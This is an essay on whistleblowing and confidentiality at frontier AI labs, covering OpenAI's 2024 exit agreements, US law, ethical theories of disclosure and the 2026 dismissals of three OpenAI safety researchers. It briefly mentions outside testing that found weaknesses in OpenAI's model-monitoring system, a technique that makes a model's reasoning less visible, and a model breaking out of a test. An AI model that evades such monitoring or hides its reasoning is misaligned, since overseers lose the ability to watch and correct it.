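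One document often contains all four kinds of information. A report on a failed safety test might include the exact prompts that defeated the safeguards, the testers' names, the amount of computing power used in training and the conclusion that the model was not ready. A legislator deciding whether companies test properly needs only the conclusion. An insider who describes it in her own words does much less damage than one who forwards the file, but she can't offer the document as proof. Gladstone's sources told it that lab security was weak. That was useful for the public to know, but a list of the weaknesses should go only to somebody who can fix them.

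### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI tied silence to shares in two steps. When someone resigned, the company sent a letter telling them to sign a release of claims within 60 days in order to keep their vested units, as it called its shares. The release contained the promises about silence:

- The leaver would make no disparaging statement about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This promise had no end date.
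- The leaver would "now and forever" keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. If one of those people talked, the leaver was liable.
- If the leaver broke the agreement, OpenAI could recover the units and its legal fees.
- Disputes would go to private arbitration and not to a court.

Employers often pay severance in exchange for promises like these. OpenAI only let departing staff who signed keep shares they had already earned. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back such shares was "egregious and unusual".

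Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022, quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and refused to sign. In an online discussion started by a forum user called simeon_c, he explained that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He estimated that the shares he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He added that he was still not completely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining remained in force.

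On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox published its first article about the agreements. In the passage that Willison copied to his weblog, the reporter wrote that the agreement forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Both statements slightly overstate the release OpenAI used, which banned disparaging statements likely to hurt the company's reputation and required secrecy about the agreement's terms. The difference was small in practice, because former employees could not explain their silence without revealing a term, and few people would risk a fortune on an arbitrator finding their criticism fair.

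Sam Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said in a leaked message to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox responded on 22 May with documents that Kwon and Altman had signed. Kwon had signed a separation letter with the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held the staff's shares. Several passages in them gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Altman's signature made him responsible for those passages, though it doesn't prove that he read every clause. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked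 how they had got there without his knowledge.

The same documents showed how the company pressured departing employees. The letter allowed 60 days, but in two cases OpenAI gave people seven days to sign long and complicated papers. When one of them asked for another week to find a lawyer, a company representative insisted on the original deadline. After another former employee rejected the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales where staff of a private company can sell their shares. He would have kept shares that he could not sell, so Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity would still have been true.

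Most departing employees signed, so OpenAI had little need to carry out its threat to cancel their shares. The fact that it never cancelled anyone's shares is therefore weak evidence that the clause was harmless.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The reversal was complete six days after the first article. According to simeon_c, Kokotajlo later got back the units he had been willing to give up.

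OpenAI did not rule out excluding critics from share sales. When Vox asked, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. The confidentiality agreements also stayed in force. Less than two weeks later, Platformer noted, the signers of the Right to Warn letter cited them as a reason they could not voice their concerns.

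Participants in the forum discussion noticed that the affair also made former employees' silence harder to interpret. Outsiders tend to take such silence as mild approval of the company. But if a company can buy silence and keep the agreement secret, outsiders can't tell whether former staff are quiet because they are satisfied or because they signed. One participant proposed that people publicly list every non-disclosure agreement they have signed and roughly what it covers. Another replied that most such agreements are trivial and that the important duties of secrecy are often unwritten. Listing only non-disparagement agreements would answer most of that objection.

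### Leavers' terms since 2024

Anthropic changed its terms in the weeks after the OpenAI affair. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that it had been removing them since 1 June and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, though Anthropic would continue to honour its obligations under mutual agreements. Anthropic publicly renounced the clauses in July 2024, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

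In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked several labs whether any of their agreements could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns, and published the answers in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic said it used no such restrictions. Google DeepMind said its clauses limited only public disclosure and left staff free to raise concerns with managers or regulators. OpenAI said the same of its confidentiality clauses, and added that it had no non-disparagement clauses except in particular mutual agreements.

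The institute also asked whether company policy protected people who took a serious concern to outsiders, including regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups, after internal channels had failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose "full", but in its explanatory note OpenAI mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws, not journalists. xAI said it protected outside disclosure only to a competent regulator.

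The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), a separate scoring of eight companies' policies, gave three companies ten points for protecting responsible disclosure to the media as a last resort and gave the other five none. A few labs may therefore now promise more than the law requires, but they write these policies themselves and can presumably change them.

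Meta has the worst reputation of the large American labs on this point. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". This probably refers to the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. In March 2025 Meta used a clause in her severance agreement to persuade an arbitrator to stop her from promoting her memoir about the company.

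Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies' own statements. Four days after Altman gave his account of OpenAI's exit papers, Vox published papers that contradicted it, so a departing employee would do better to rely on her contract than on a company's survey answer.

### Three limits on secrecy in US law

In 2016, Congress created an immunity for some disclosures of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). A person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets included in a court filing under seal. An employer has to mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreements, or it loses the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from an employee it didn't notify.

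According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Congress has already given staff immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials in confidence, which weakens this argument. In September 2025, however, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which contains whistleblower protections.

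The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law and does not mention breach of contract, although courts are often reluctant to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime. It also does not excuse breaking into a computer system to get the information. The disclosure may reach an official "indirectly", so someone who confided in an intermediary like Gladstone could perhaps claim the immunity, but only if they were reporting a suspected violation. Most of Gladstone's sources seem to have been describing bad practice rather than suspected violations.

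The second limit is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. It forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for threatening, in a form, to discipline employees who discussed internal investigations without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody the form had silenced. By that standard, OpenAI could not have defended itself by saying that it never carried out its threat.

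OpenAI's release allowed departing employees to give information to any state or federal agency, but required them to give up any money they might recover if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. The SEC pays successful informants a share of the penalties it collects, and in 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive such awards. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's terms in 2024. OpenAI's wording was less clear than Monolith's, because a reward for information may not count as money recovered through a claim on the informant's behalf, but it would be unreasonable to expect a departing engineer with seven days to sign to work that out.

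Securities law becomes relevant to AI safety if a lab tells investors that it tests its models thoroughly and an employee knows that it doesn't. Misleading investors about something important can break the law even when the poor testing is legal.

The third limit comes from the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. The Act can protect a letter to the public or to legislators if its subject is connected to the signers' interests as employees. It doesn't protect supervisors, which probably excludes people like Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who led teams.

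Criticism of the employer's product is harder to protect. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television station technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes but didn't mention their dispute over terms of employment. The 2024 letter, whose signers asked for protection from retaliation, was largely about working conditions, so they have a fairly strong claim to legal protection. The signers of the July 2026 letter asked the government to prepare for a slowdown in AI research, which has much less to do with their jobs. They had little need of legal protection, since several of their employers agreed with them.

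| Channel | Trade-secret immunity | Rule 21F-17 | Labour law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private talk with SEC staff | Yes, about a suspected violation | Yes, about securities law | Seldom relevant |
| Private talk with another official | Yes, about a suspected violation | No | If staff act together over working conditions |
| Off-record briefing to a journalist or non-profit | No | No | If staff act together over working conditions |
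| Open letter | No | No | If it concerns working conditions, and not for supervisors |
| Public departure | No | No | Seldom, because the person usually acts alone |

State law doesn't protect staff who disclose confidential information to journalists either. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports to a government agency or within the company, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). The constitutional right to free speech restrains governments, not private employers. An employee who gives a reporter confidential facts about her lab's models therefore relies mostly on the reporter's discretion and her employer's reluctance to sue.

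In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal describes Christopher Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Wylie told the Guardian how his former firm, Cambridge Analytica, had harvested data from about 50 million Facebook profiles, and federal inquiries followed. A company that sues a whistleblower draws more attention to what they revealed. This may protect whistleblowers better than any statute, but they cannot count on it.

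Someone who offers only an opinion needs none of these protections unless a non-disparagement clause binds them. This is the main reason removing those clauses mattered so much. Coxon's warning contained almost nothing confidential, but under OpenAI's old terms he could still have lost his shares in the company for publishing it.

### De George's conditions and Davis's reply

The law determines what a lab can do to an employee who discloses confidential information, but whether she ought to disclose it is a separate question, because her promise of confidentiality also has moral weight. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question as one about whistleblowing, and the standard account comes from the business ethicist Richard De George. Writing in 1981 about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision, he argued that engineers must report safety problems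 to their managers but have no general duty to insist that managers accept their judgment.

De George thought it permissible to go public when three conditions hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior.
3. The superior did nothing effective, and she has then exhausted the internal procedures, up to the board if necessary.

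Going public becomes a duty only if the employee also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change. The chance of success must be worth the risk to her.

Michael Davis, another philosopher, objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this account doesn't fit actual whistleblowers, who seldom prevent the harm. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, testified after it exploded and killed its crew. De George's conditions cannot explain why he should have testified, because it was too late to save anyone on board.

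Davis instead based the duty on complicity, so the point of speaking is to stop taking part in the wrong. In his view, people must reveal what they know from their work for an organisation they joined voluntarily if they believe that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true. Davis does not require a good chance of success, or harm in De George's sense.

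Suppose a researcher who trains models at a frontier lab thinks there is a 5% chance that a system her company builds within a few years will escape control and kill a great many people. She has no document that shows this, and as far as she knows the company has broken no law.

De George's first condition is hard to apply to her, because he wrote of harm that a company *will* do, and she thinks it probably won't. Still, nobody would let an airline fly a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, so it seems reasonable to count a small chance of an enormous harm as a serious threat. She can easily meet the reporting conditions, but they serve little purpose in her case, because De George imagined managers who didn't know about a defect or refused to believe in it. If Samuel Marks is right that fear at Anthropic increases with seniority, her managers may agree with her and carry on anyway. She is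 then permitted to go public but has no duty to, because she lacks the evidence that a duty would require.

Critics can fairly object that De George's rule sets an impossible standard, because nobody can document an accident involving a system that doesn't exist yet. The duty to warn might begin only after a warning had stopped being useful. But if the rule required no evidence, every anxious employee would have a duty to publish her fears. Someone who speaks privately to an official should need less evidence than someone who publishes an accusation, because the official can investigate before anyone acts.

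Davis's account is more demanding for her. It concerns moral wrongdoing, so it can apply even though no law has been broken. A lab might wrong the public by exposing people to a risk they never accepted, even if no catastrophe happens, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he endangered. If she is justified in believing this, and right, her work on training makes her complicit and she has to speak, even if nobody listens.

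It is unclear whether she is right. If the usual argument for staying at a careful lab is sound, the company may be doing nothing wrong by continuing. Davis's theory cannot settle this for her, because the answer depends on a forecast about rival companies, and well-informed people disagree about it. The theory also fits her case oddly, since it gives her a duty to reveal what she knows, but she knows little about the danger that outsiders don't.

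A staff member can publish her opinion and say that she holds it as someone who works on AI. Neither is confidential, so sharing them doesn't betray anyone's trust. Hubinger did roughly this when he gave his own estimate of the risk.

Her situation changes if she also knows one confidential fact, for example that managers refused a request for two more months of testing. Disclosing this would embarrass the company but help no competitor or attacker, so the company has only a modest claim to her silence. An official could also check it. On either theory, she has a much stronger case for disclosing that fact than for handing over the whole test report. Legal protection is narrower, because the federal trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation. But California's SB 53 protects certain reports of a "specific and substantial" danger even when no law has been broken. The refused request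 might be specific enough, though a general fear about the next few years is not.

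## Trust between staff, employers and outside groups

When staff disclose internal information, trust can break down between an employer and its staff, between a lab and the outside groups that examine its models, and between a source and the person she confides in. If a researcher tells an official that her managers refused two more months of testing, the official learns something useful, but her company may let fewer employees see test results. An uninvolved outside evaluator may find it harder to get access next time, and the researcher now depends on the official to keep her name secret. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 strained all of these relationships.

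### Narrower access and guarded memos

A company that can't identify a leaker can still reduce the number of people who could leak in future. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which confines knowledge of a project to a small group. While the company was building its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI was worried mainly about foreign spies, but the policy would also work against leaks to newspapers.

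When a company restricts access to information to prevent leaks, fewer people can notice a problem. Suppose 200 employees can read the test results for a new model, and each has an independent 1% chance of spotting a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the company cuts the group to 20, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking the results, the cut also lowers the risk of a leak from 18% to 2%. Some employees are better at finding flaws than others, so a company that keeps its 20 best testers loses much less than this calculation suggests. But if it fears leaks to safety groups, it may start by excluding employees with friends in those groups, and some of those employees will be its best testers.

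Leaks also affect what managers are willing to write down. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff why the company would seek investment from Gulf states even though he disliked the idea of enriching dictators. The message was unusually frank about a difficult decision, and the public had good reason to be interested in it. But the leak made such messages less likely, and staff also benefit from that kind of frankness.

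A leak in March 2026 did more harm. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, The Information published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the administration disliked the company partly because it had not offered "dictator-style praise" to President Trump. He apologised the next day for the tone, said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and described recent talks with the Pentagon as productive. On the day the memo appeared, Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk. The leak probably didn't cause this, because the defence secretary had announced the decision several days earlier, but it can't have helped the talks. A chief executive who has had to apologise for a leaked memo will probably write the next one expecting it to leak, and his staff will learn less from it.

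### What an evaluator depends on

Outside evaluators mostly examine frontier models at a lab's invitation. The lab trusts them with confidential information, and they trust it to show them what matters and let them publish their findings. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described one such arrangement. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models internally. METR reported weaknesses in the older version it had examined. OpenAI told METR it had patched those that affected the version in use, but METR said it had not evaluated this claim.

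An evaluator's report will contain more caveats of that kind if a lab responds to a leak by narrowing access. The lab can do this without cancelling a contract. An evaluator needs someone inside the lab who knows which logs are worth reading and will say so unprompted. If that person becomes afraid to answer anything beyond the literal question, the evaluator keeps the same formal access but learns much less.

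Too much trust is also a risk. An evaluator that relies on a lab's goodwill may soften its findings to keep that goodwill, and an employee may hesitate to confide in an organisation that works closely with her managers.

### Subpoenas to non-profit groups

A recipient can expose a source through carelessness or by ignoring the agreed terms of attribution. It may also receive a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its corporate restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised the restructuring, according to NBC News.

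One was Encode, which later helped organise the July 2026 open letter. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time with a demand for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called The Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked him to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

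Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask who was behind Encode, because Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case. That is a fair reason to ask about Encode's funding, but it hardly explains a demand for its conversations with former employees. Calvin said Encode had refused to hand over its private communications and that OpenAI had not replied to the refusal. Even so, any former employee who had confided in one of these groups had reason to worry for some weeks. Most US states give journalists some legal protection against having to name a source. Policy groups usually have no such protection, although a nervous engineer might well think it safer to confide in them than in a journalist.

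Joshua Achiam, the senior OpenAI employee who objected publicly, wrote that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He stayed at the company, which is some evidence that it tolerates open criticism from staff who disclose nothing confidential.

People who worry about subpoenas often use Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. Deletion protects sources because a group can't hand over messages it no longer has. However, it may be illegal to keep deleting messages after a legal demand arrives. An employer that discovers messages set to disappear may also conclude that an employee had something to hide.

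### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining, all three contributed to a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, where people or other programs read a model's intermediate reasoning for signs of danger. Korbak and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

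On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's newest model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the technique improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people, and that OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Later that month OpenAI's security staff called three safety researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

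The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The headline of Washenko's *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (2026), published the same day, mentioned an external AI safety group as the alleged recipient.

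A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter that they sent to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI and also published. Each had been given, or had heard, a different reason for losing their job, and they addressed each reason in turn.

- **METR.** Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the reason, given only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X. In the letter, he and his colleagues said that the company was writing its policies for the investigation as it went along and that he had made every effort to follow them as they stood.
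- **Work across companies.** Balesni was working on commitments between labs to keep their models' reasoning readable. He said that he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- **An executive's email.** Wang said OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. Messages from both inboxes appeared together, she opened a sensitive one by accident, and she told the executive within minutes.
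- **The press leak.** All three denied being The Information's source and said they did not know who was. The article, they wrote, had undermined their own efforts to get labs to agree on limits.

They also mentioned a rumour that one of them had shared a board-level memo. They said that OpenAI had never raised this with them and that they believed the rumour was based on a mistake.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the matter a "significant breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as insisting that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni, however, believed OpenAI had fired them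 for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

On 22 October, the Journal reported that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. Free Press Journal's summary of the story said OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its model designs. The company considered Signal unapproved, but said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

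| Subject | Undisputed | Disputed | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Korbak was its technical contact | Whether he broke rules in how he dealt with it | The messages, and the rules at the time |
| Work across companies | Balesni shared material with outsiders | Whether any of it was still sensitive | The material |
| Executive's email | Wang had access and opened a sensitive message | Whether this was misconduct or an accident | The message, and her requests to IT |
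| Article on Astra | It appeared on 1 September | Whether any of the three helped its author | What OpenAI's search for the source found |
| Signal | Some of the three used it with Greenblatt, by the Journal's account | Whether they sent him confidential designs | The chats |

Both sides have reasons to promote their own version of events. The three researchers want their reputations back, and because they did not choose to leave, their dismissal is weaker evidence of sincerity than Jacob Coxon's sacrifice was. OpenAI wants to look secure to investors and welcoming to critics. Wang's account is the easiest to test, because a request to IT and a message sent promptly to the executive would both leave records. OpenAI has those records and has not publicly contradicted her, though companies seldom discuss individual employees in such detail.

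The two accounts could also both be true. OpenAI may have looked for The Information's source, failed to show that it was any of these three, and fired them for other things it found during the search. A search that thorough would probably show that many employees had broken some rule. Whether OpenAI treated the three fairly therefore depends partly on how it treats other employees, such as salespeople, when it finds an unapproved messaging app on their phones, and nobody has disclosed that.

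### When rules change during an incident

Whether any of the three leaked depends on what OpenAI had authorised. Korbak's statement "Talking to METR was my job" establishes that OpenAI authorised him to talk to METR, but not that he could tell METR everything he knew or use any means to do so. A company can approve the recipient but still object to the information shared or the app used to share it.

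An employee who sends an approved document over an unapproved app has broken a security rule, perhaps a serious one, but hasn't leaked anything. OpenAI's public wording, about handling information "outside established company procedures", would cover both that employee and one who gave away the design of a new model. OpenAI's public statements could therefore all be accurate even if none of the three leaked anything.

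Suppose an outside evaluator investigating an incident asks its contact, an employee at the lab, for a log of the model's actions. No written rule covers the log, and her manager is asleep. She removes the customers' names and sends it. Two days later, the legal department bans sharing logs outside the company. She hasn't leaked, because her task was to help the evaluator understand the incident and the ban didn't exist yet. If she had also sent an unrelated diagram of an unreleased model, that would have been a leak even without a written rule, because nothing in her task called for it.

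The difficult cases lie between these two. An expert might learn something about the model's design from the log. The employee may believe in good faith that she has removed everything sensitive, while a security specialist who knows what rivals are looking for would disagree. Balesni may have been in this position. He says he edited documents before sharing them, and outsiders can't judge how well he did it.

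He also says that senior people supported his work. In Pozen's terms, this would make his disclosures "pleaks", which the organisation tolerates without having approved each one. Tolerance gives the employee little protection, because an executive who says a project sounds valuable hasn't agreed to sending any particular document, and may remember the conversation differently after an embarrassing article. An email listing what the employee intends to send, to whom and how would protect her much better than general encouragement.

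If the disappearing messages exchanged with Greenblatt are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained model designs. Greenblatt is known for his work at Redwood Research, which had OpenAI's permission to test its monitoring system that summer. But permission for one project doesn't extend to conversations about another, and EconoTimes describes the testing as separate from the dispute.

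A lab can hardly avoid writing rules during an emergency nobody foresaw. But it can choose not to apply them retroactively, and it can name someone to approve urgent requests within an hour. OpenAI hasn't said that it did either during the Hugging Face investigation.

### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in 2024

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner worked on the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent some time in safety, and that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the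 failed attempt to remove Sam Altman.

Much less is public about Izmailov's case. Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it in *OpenAI #8* and called it the story "at least according to Leopold". Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security measures, which he had checked for sensitive material and then shared with three outside researchers for comment. He called this normal practice at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential in the document, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

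He had also sent board members a memo that described OpenAI's security against foreign spies as badly inadequate. He said the company reprimanded him for this and later told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

These events resemble those of 2026. In both years, OpenAI accused safety researchers of mishandling information, and at least one of them replied that he had shared an edited document with outside experts, as people there normally did. OpenAI may be using its information rules against inconvenient safety staff, or safety researchers, who have many friends outside the company and a strong sense of purpose, may tend to trust their own judgment about what is harmless. Five people are too few to decide between these explanations. It would help to know how often OpenAI dismisses other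 kinds of staff for the same thing. For comparison, Meta said in February 2025 that it had fired about 20 employees for leaking, and nobody suggested that they were safety researchers.

Aschenbrenner chose his three readers himself, whereas OpenAI had chosen METR and made Korbak its contact. An employee who read about Aschenbrenner's 2024 case could have decided to share documents only with people the company had approved. If Korbak's account is right, that precaution would not have protected the employee's job.

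### For and against strict enforcement

The first argument for strict rules is security. A company can't take back a model's design once it leaks, and a well-meaning recipient may have a poorly secured phone. People worried about AI, including Gladstone's sources and Aschenbrenner, have complained for years that the labs are too easy to steal from. A lab that takes this complaint seriously has to control which apps its staff use and what they send, even when their motives are good. OpenAI also had a recent reason to worry about its employees. According to Free Press Journal, the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

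Strict rules also protect debate within a company, because people argue less candidly when they expect a leak. Someone who waits two weeks for permission to share a document has a fair complaint if a colleague sends it at once and keeps his job because he meant well. An unsolved leak also leaves everybody under suspicion. If Korbak and colleagues are telling the truth, somebody else's leak spoiled their negotiations with other labs and led investigators to their phones.

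The argument that enforcement discourages safety work rests on incentives. An employee may be able to help an evaluator by answering a question that the rules might not allow her to answer. If there is a 2% chance that the answer gets her fired, and losing her job would cost her $2 million in pay and shares, answering has an expected cost of $40,000. The benefit goes mostly to the public. Nobody at a lab loses a job for telling an evaluator too little, so she will keep quiet whenever the rule is unclear. Rules are least clear during a new kind of incident, which is when an evaluator most needs her help.

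An OpenAI employee who expects the company to ask for her phone has to consider every private conversation on it, including those with people who never agreed to let OpenAI read their messages. She may stop talking to outside researchers, even about published work. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three researchers as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible, so colleagues who share that aim have particular reason to see what happened to them as a warning.

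The extent of this is unknown. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". They are in touch with people at OpenAI and may well be right, but they have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. METR could provide better evidence by reporting whether OpenAI's employees now take longer to answer its questions or refuse more of them.

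The argument from incentives doesn't depend on believing the researchers, however, and it mainly counts against unclear rules. Staff can accept a strict rule if they know what it is. The arguments for strictness are also weaker when nobody can tell what the company is punishing, because a rule that staff don't understand can't guide them towards safer ways of sharing. OpenAI has some good reasons to keep its evidence private, such as protecting employees' privacy and not repeating the secrets at issue, but it could still publish the rule.

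Korbak and colleagues asked for this in their letter. They also urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. On 23 October EconoTimes reported that the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. The report mentioned no lawsuit and no new rules on outside contacts. The contracts would be a sensible place for such rules, since METR's staff also need to know which of their questions could get someone at OpenAI fired.

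## What these channels have achieved

Staff who warn outsiders can lose shares, colleagues and sometimes their jobs. The effects of their warnings are harder to establish, because the events that lead staff to speak, such as a model breaking out of a test, also push governments and companies to act. When a company changes course a week after an open letter, the same incident may have prompted both.

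### Levels of effect and tests of credit

A warning can have an effect at four levels:

- Attention: people outside the lab read the warning and reporters cover it.
- A place on the political agenda: someone with public power spends time on it, for example by holding a hearing or introducing a bill.
- A changed company decision: a lab does something that it would not otherwise have done.
- A law or binding rule: a lab that ignores it can face a penalty.

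A public warning can change a company's policy without legislation. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped its exit terms for departing employees six days after Vox first reported on them.

Timing is the easiest way to test whether a warning contributed to what followed. Anthropic began removing its non-disparagement clauses on 1 June 2024, three days before the Right to Warn letter came out, so the letter can't have caused that. The reasons decision-makers give also help, although a politician may exaggerate her witnesses' influence to flatter them, and a chief executive may not want to admit that a former employee influenced him.

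Working out what would have happened anyway is much harder, because nobody can observe it. The best substitute is usually evidence of what the decision-makers were already planning. The remaining test is whether the change lasted, since a company can make a pledge during a week of bad headlines and drop it a year later.

### From the Right to Warn letter to SB 53

The 2024 letter is the best documented case. Its signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request and published in June 2025, cites the letter and suggests that lawmakers consider extending protection beyond reports of lawbreaking. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, which protects some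 reports that do not allege lawbreaking.

An argument that thirteen people made in a letter in June 2024 therefore appeared in a statute less than sixteen months later. The statute's whistleblower provisions did not originate in the report by Newsom's experts. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, announced the provisions on 28 February 2025, and the experts did not release a draft of their report until 18 March. The report may have helped the provisions survive and may have influenced their wording.

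Wiener had also included whistleblower protections in SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that he introduced before the letter existed and that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He would probably have tried again without the letter. OpenAI's exit papers, which were already public, gave legislators a vivid example of a lab silencing its staff. The signers may have helped most by explaining why protections limited to lawbreaking would miss most of what AI researchers worry about. The report cites the letter, but its conclusion could have been the same without it.

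The signers also got much less than they asked for. California protected staff who take their concerns to officials or to certain people inside the company, but it added no protection for those who give confidential information to a newspaper.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so it has lasted longer than most of the promises companies have made under pressure. A federal hold on state AI legislation could still override it. The White House supported a failed attempt to impose a ten-year hold, according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*.

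### What Google and OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon

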